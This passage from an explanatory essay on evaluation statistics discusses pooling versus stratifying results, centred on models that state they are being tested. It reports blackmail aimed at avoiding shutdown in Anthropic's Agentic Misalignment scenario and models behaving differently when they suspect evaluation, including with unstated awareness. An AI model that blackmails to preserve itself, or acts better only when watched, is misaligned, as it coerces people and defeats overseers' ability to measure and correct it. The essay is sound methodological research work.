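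The correlation across languages may help an evaluator decide where written reasoning matters most, although it is based on eight languages, two of which account for most of the variation in training text. It is not evidence that, within a language, less confident answers depend more on their reasoning than confident ones.

### Runs in which the model says it is being tested

Evaluators sometimes split results by whether a model says it is being tested. In a well-known example from 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail appeared to be the model's only way to protect its goals.

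In one variant, the model was told to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting. A passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog identifies the model as Claude Opus 4. It blackmailed in 55% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was being evaluated, according to figures thezvi relays in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*.

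The large gap suggests that ordinary tests could underestimate misconduct. But the model reached the conclusions itself rather than being assigned them by the researchers, so something else could have affected both the conclusion and the behaviour. Suppose the model commits blackmail in 5% of 1,000 cautious runs and 60% of 1,000 hasty ones, whatever it says about being tested.

| | Model says "test" | Model says "real" |
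| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious runs | 45 of 900 blackmail (5%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Hasty runs | 30 of 50 (60%) | 570 of 950 (60%) |
| All runs | 75 of 950 (8%) | 575 of 1,050 (55%) |

The pooled gap is close to the published one, although the statement has no effect on behaviour in either kind of run. Convincing this model that every run was real would leave its blackmail rate at 32.5%. If the belief caused the difference, the rate would rise to about 55%. A model's inclination to blackmail could also cause the statement, if the model describes the situation as real to justify its choice.

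Asking the question may have changed the behaviour. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96% of runs. A pooled rate must lie between its group rates, so no mix of 55% and 6.5% can produce 96%. Either the instruction to consider the question or some other difference between the prompts must have made blackmail less common.

Researchers have since tried to change the belief directly. A talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes an experiment in Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card that suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. With those features suppressed, the model produced far fewer statements that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. This is better evidence of a causal effect than the blackmail split, but suppressing such features could change more than the model's belief about being tested.

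*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* located activity related to test awareness in several open models and steered the models towards or away from it. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the effects on safety-related behaviour varied in size and direction between models, so one model's results, split by test awareness, are a poor guide to another's.

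Experiments that edit what a model says about being tested have given mixed results. Outside researchers inserted sentences about being tested into the reasoning of eight open models, and used inserted sentences on other subjects as a comparison. Sentences added about a third of the way through had almost no effect on any of four benchmarks. Sentences added at the very start had a larger effect, and moved political answers 11 points towards neutrality. The researchers suggest that models may settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. Another group reached a different conclusion, but tested only Kimi K2.5 on a single benchmark.

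The results for the eight models were also pooled, which hid some large shifts that partly cancelled out. On political questions, GPT-OSS-120B gave left-leaning answers 26 points more often when it mentioned being tested, while other models that changed became more neutral.

The content of the statement also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes between a model stating that the user is testing its abilities and stating that the user is testing its boundaries. Its abstract reports that Qwen3-32B complied with potentially harmful requests 24 to 46 points more often after the first kind of statement. Inserting the abilities statement into reasoning that had neither also led to fewer refusals than inserting the boundaries statement. That experiment shows that the wording can affect behaviour, but not how either version compares with ordinary use. An evaluator who counts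 both as "test awareness" is pooling two groups of responses with very different compliance rates.

A model can also respond to a test without mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to write Python type hints more often in test-like settings. They resampled the reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The models still used type hints more often in test-like settings than in ordinary ones, by 7 points for one model and 65 for another. Runs that don't mention a test therefore can't be assumed to be runs in which the model believes the situation is real.

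Comparing the two groups isn't always possible. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it tested on scenarios like the blackmail one. It also found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, and plausibility could itself affect behaviour.

Some evaluators respond to test awareness by selecting runs. In case studies from 2026, Anthropic chose its main examples from transcripts in which the model did not say it was being evaluated, and acknowledged that this falls far short of ruling out subtler awareness. This selection is reasonable for showing what a model can do, but it could badly mislead if used to estimate a misconduct rate. In the invented example above, leaving out the runs that mention a test would raise the blackmail rate from 32.5% to 55%, even though mentioning the test changes nothing. *Evaluation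 Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a more cautious response, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model said too often that it was being tested.

### When to pool and when to stratify

Stratifying, or comparing like groups separately, was right for models A and B because the evaluator chose the kind of cue before either model responded. In other cases with similar numbers, pooling the groups can be the right choice.

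Suppose a developer randomly assigns 200 runs to an old prompt or a new one that encourages an agent to check with the user before acting. The agent breaks a rule in 5% of the runs where it checks and 50% of the runs where it doesn't.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent checks with the user | 1 of 20 breaks a rule (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Agent does not check | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
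| All runs | 41 of 100 (41%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

Within each group, the prompts do equally well. The pooled comparison is the right one because the new prompt's entire benefit comes from making the agent check more often, which stratifying would hide.

The right comparison depends on how the groups arose, which can't be determined from the counts alone. Question difficulty, language and type of cue are fixed before a run begins, so the model's behaviour in that run can't affect them. If their mix differs between two systems and affects the result, the evaluator should compare the systems within each group. Correctness, reasoning length and statements about being tested arise during the run, so stratifying by them may remove part of the effect under study or create a false one. It is still useful for predicting what a particular kind of run is likely to contain.

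Disclosure rates fall between these cases. The type of cue is fixed in advance, but the mix of cues among the influenced answers depends on which cues sway the model. The disclosure rate for each cue measures how readily a model discloses that cue, while the joint rate of influence without disclosure also depends on how easily the model is swayed. To get a single disclosure rate, an evaluator can weight the cues the same way for both models, preferably by how often each cue would influence answers in real use. If those weights are unknown, the evaluator can try several sets and report whether the ranking changes.

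Sometimes neither pooling the results nor splitting them answers the question. In the blackmail test, the pooled rate describes behaviour in an artificial scenario, and splitting the runs by belief compares groups that may have differed in other ways. To show that the belief itself affects behaviour, researchers need an experiment that changes the belief directly.

Reweighting can't make up for missing cases either. If a test contains only open cues, no weighting of its results can show how often a model discloses hidden ones.
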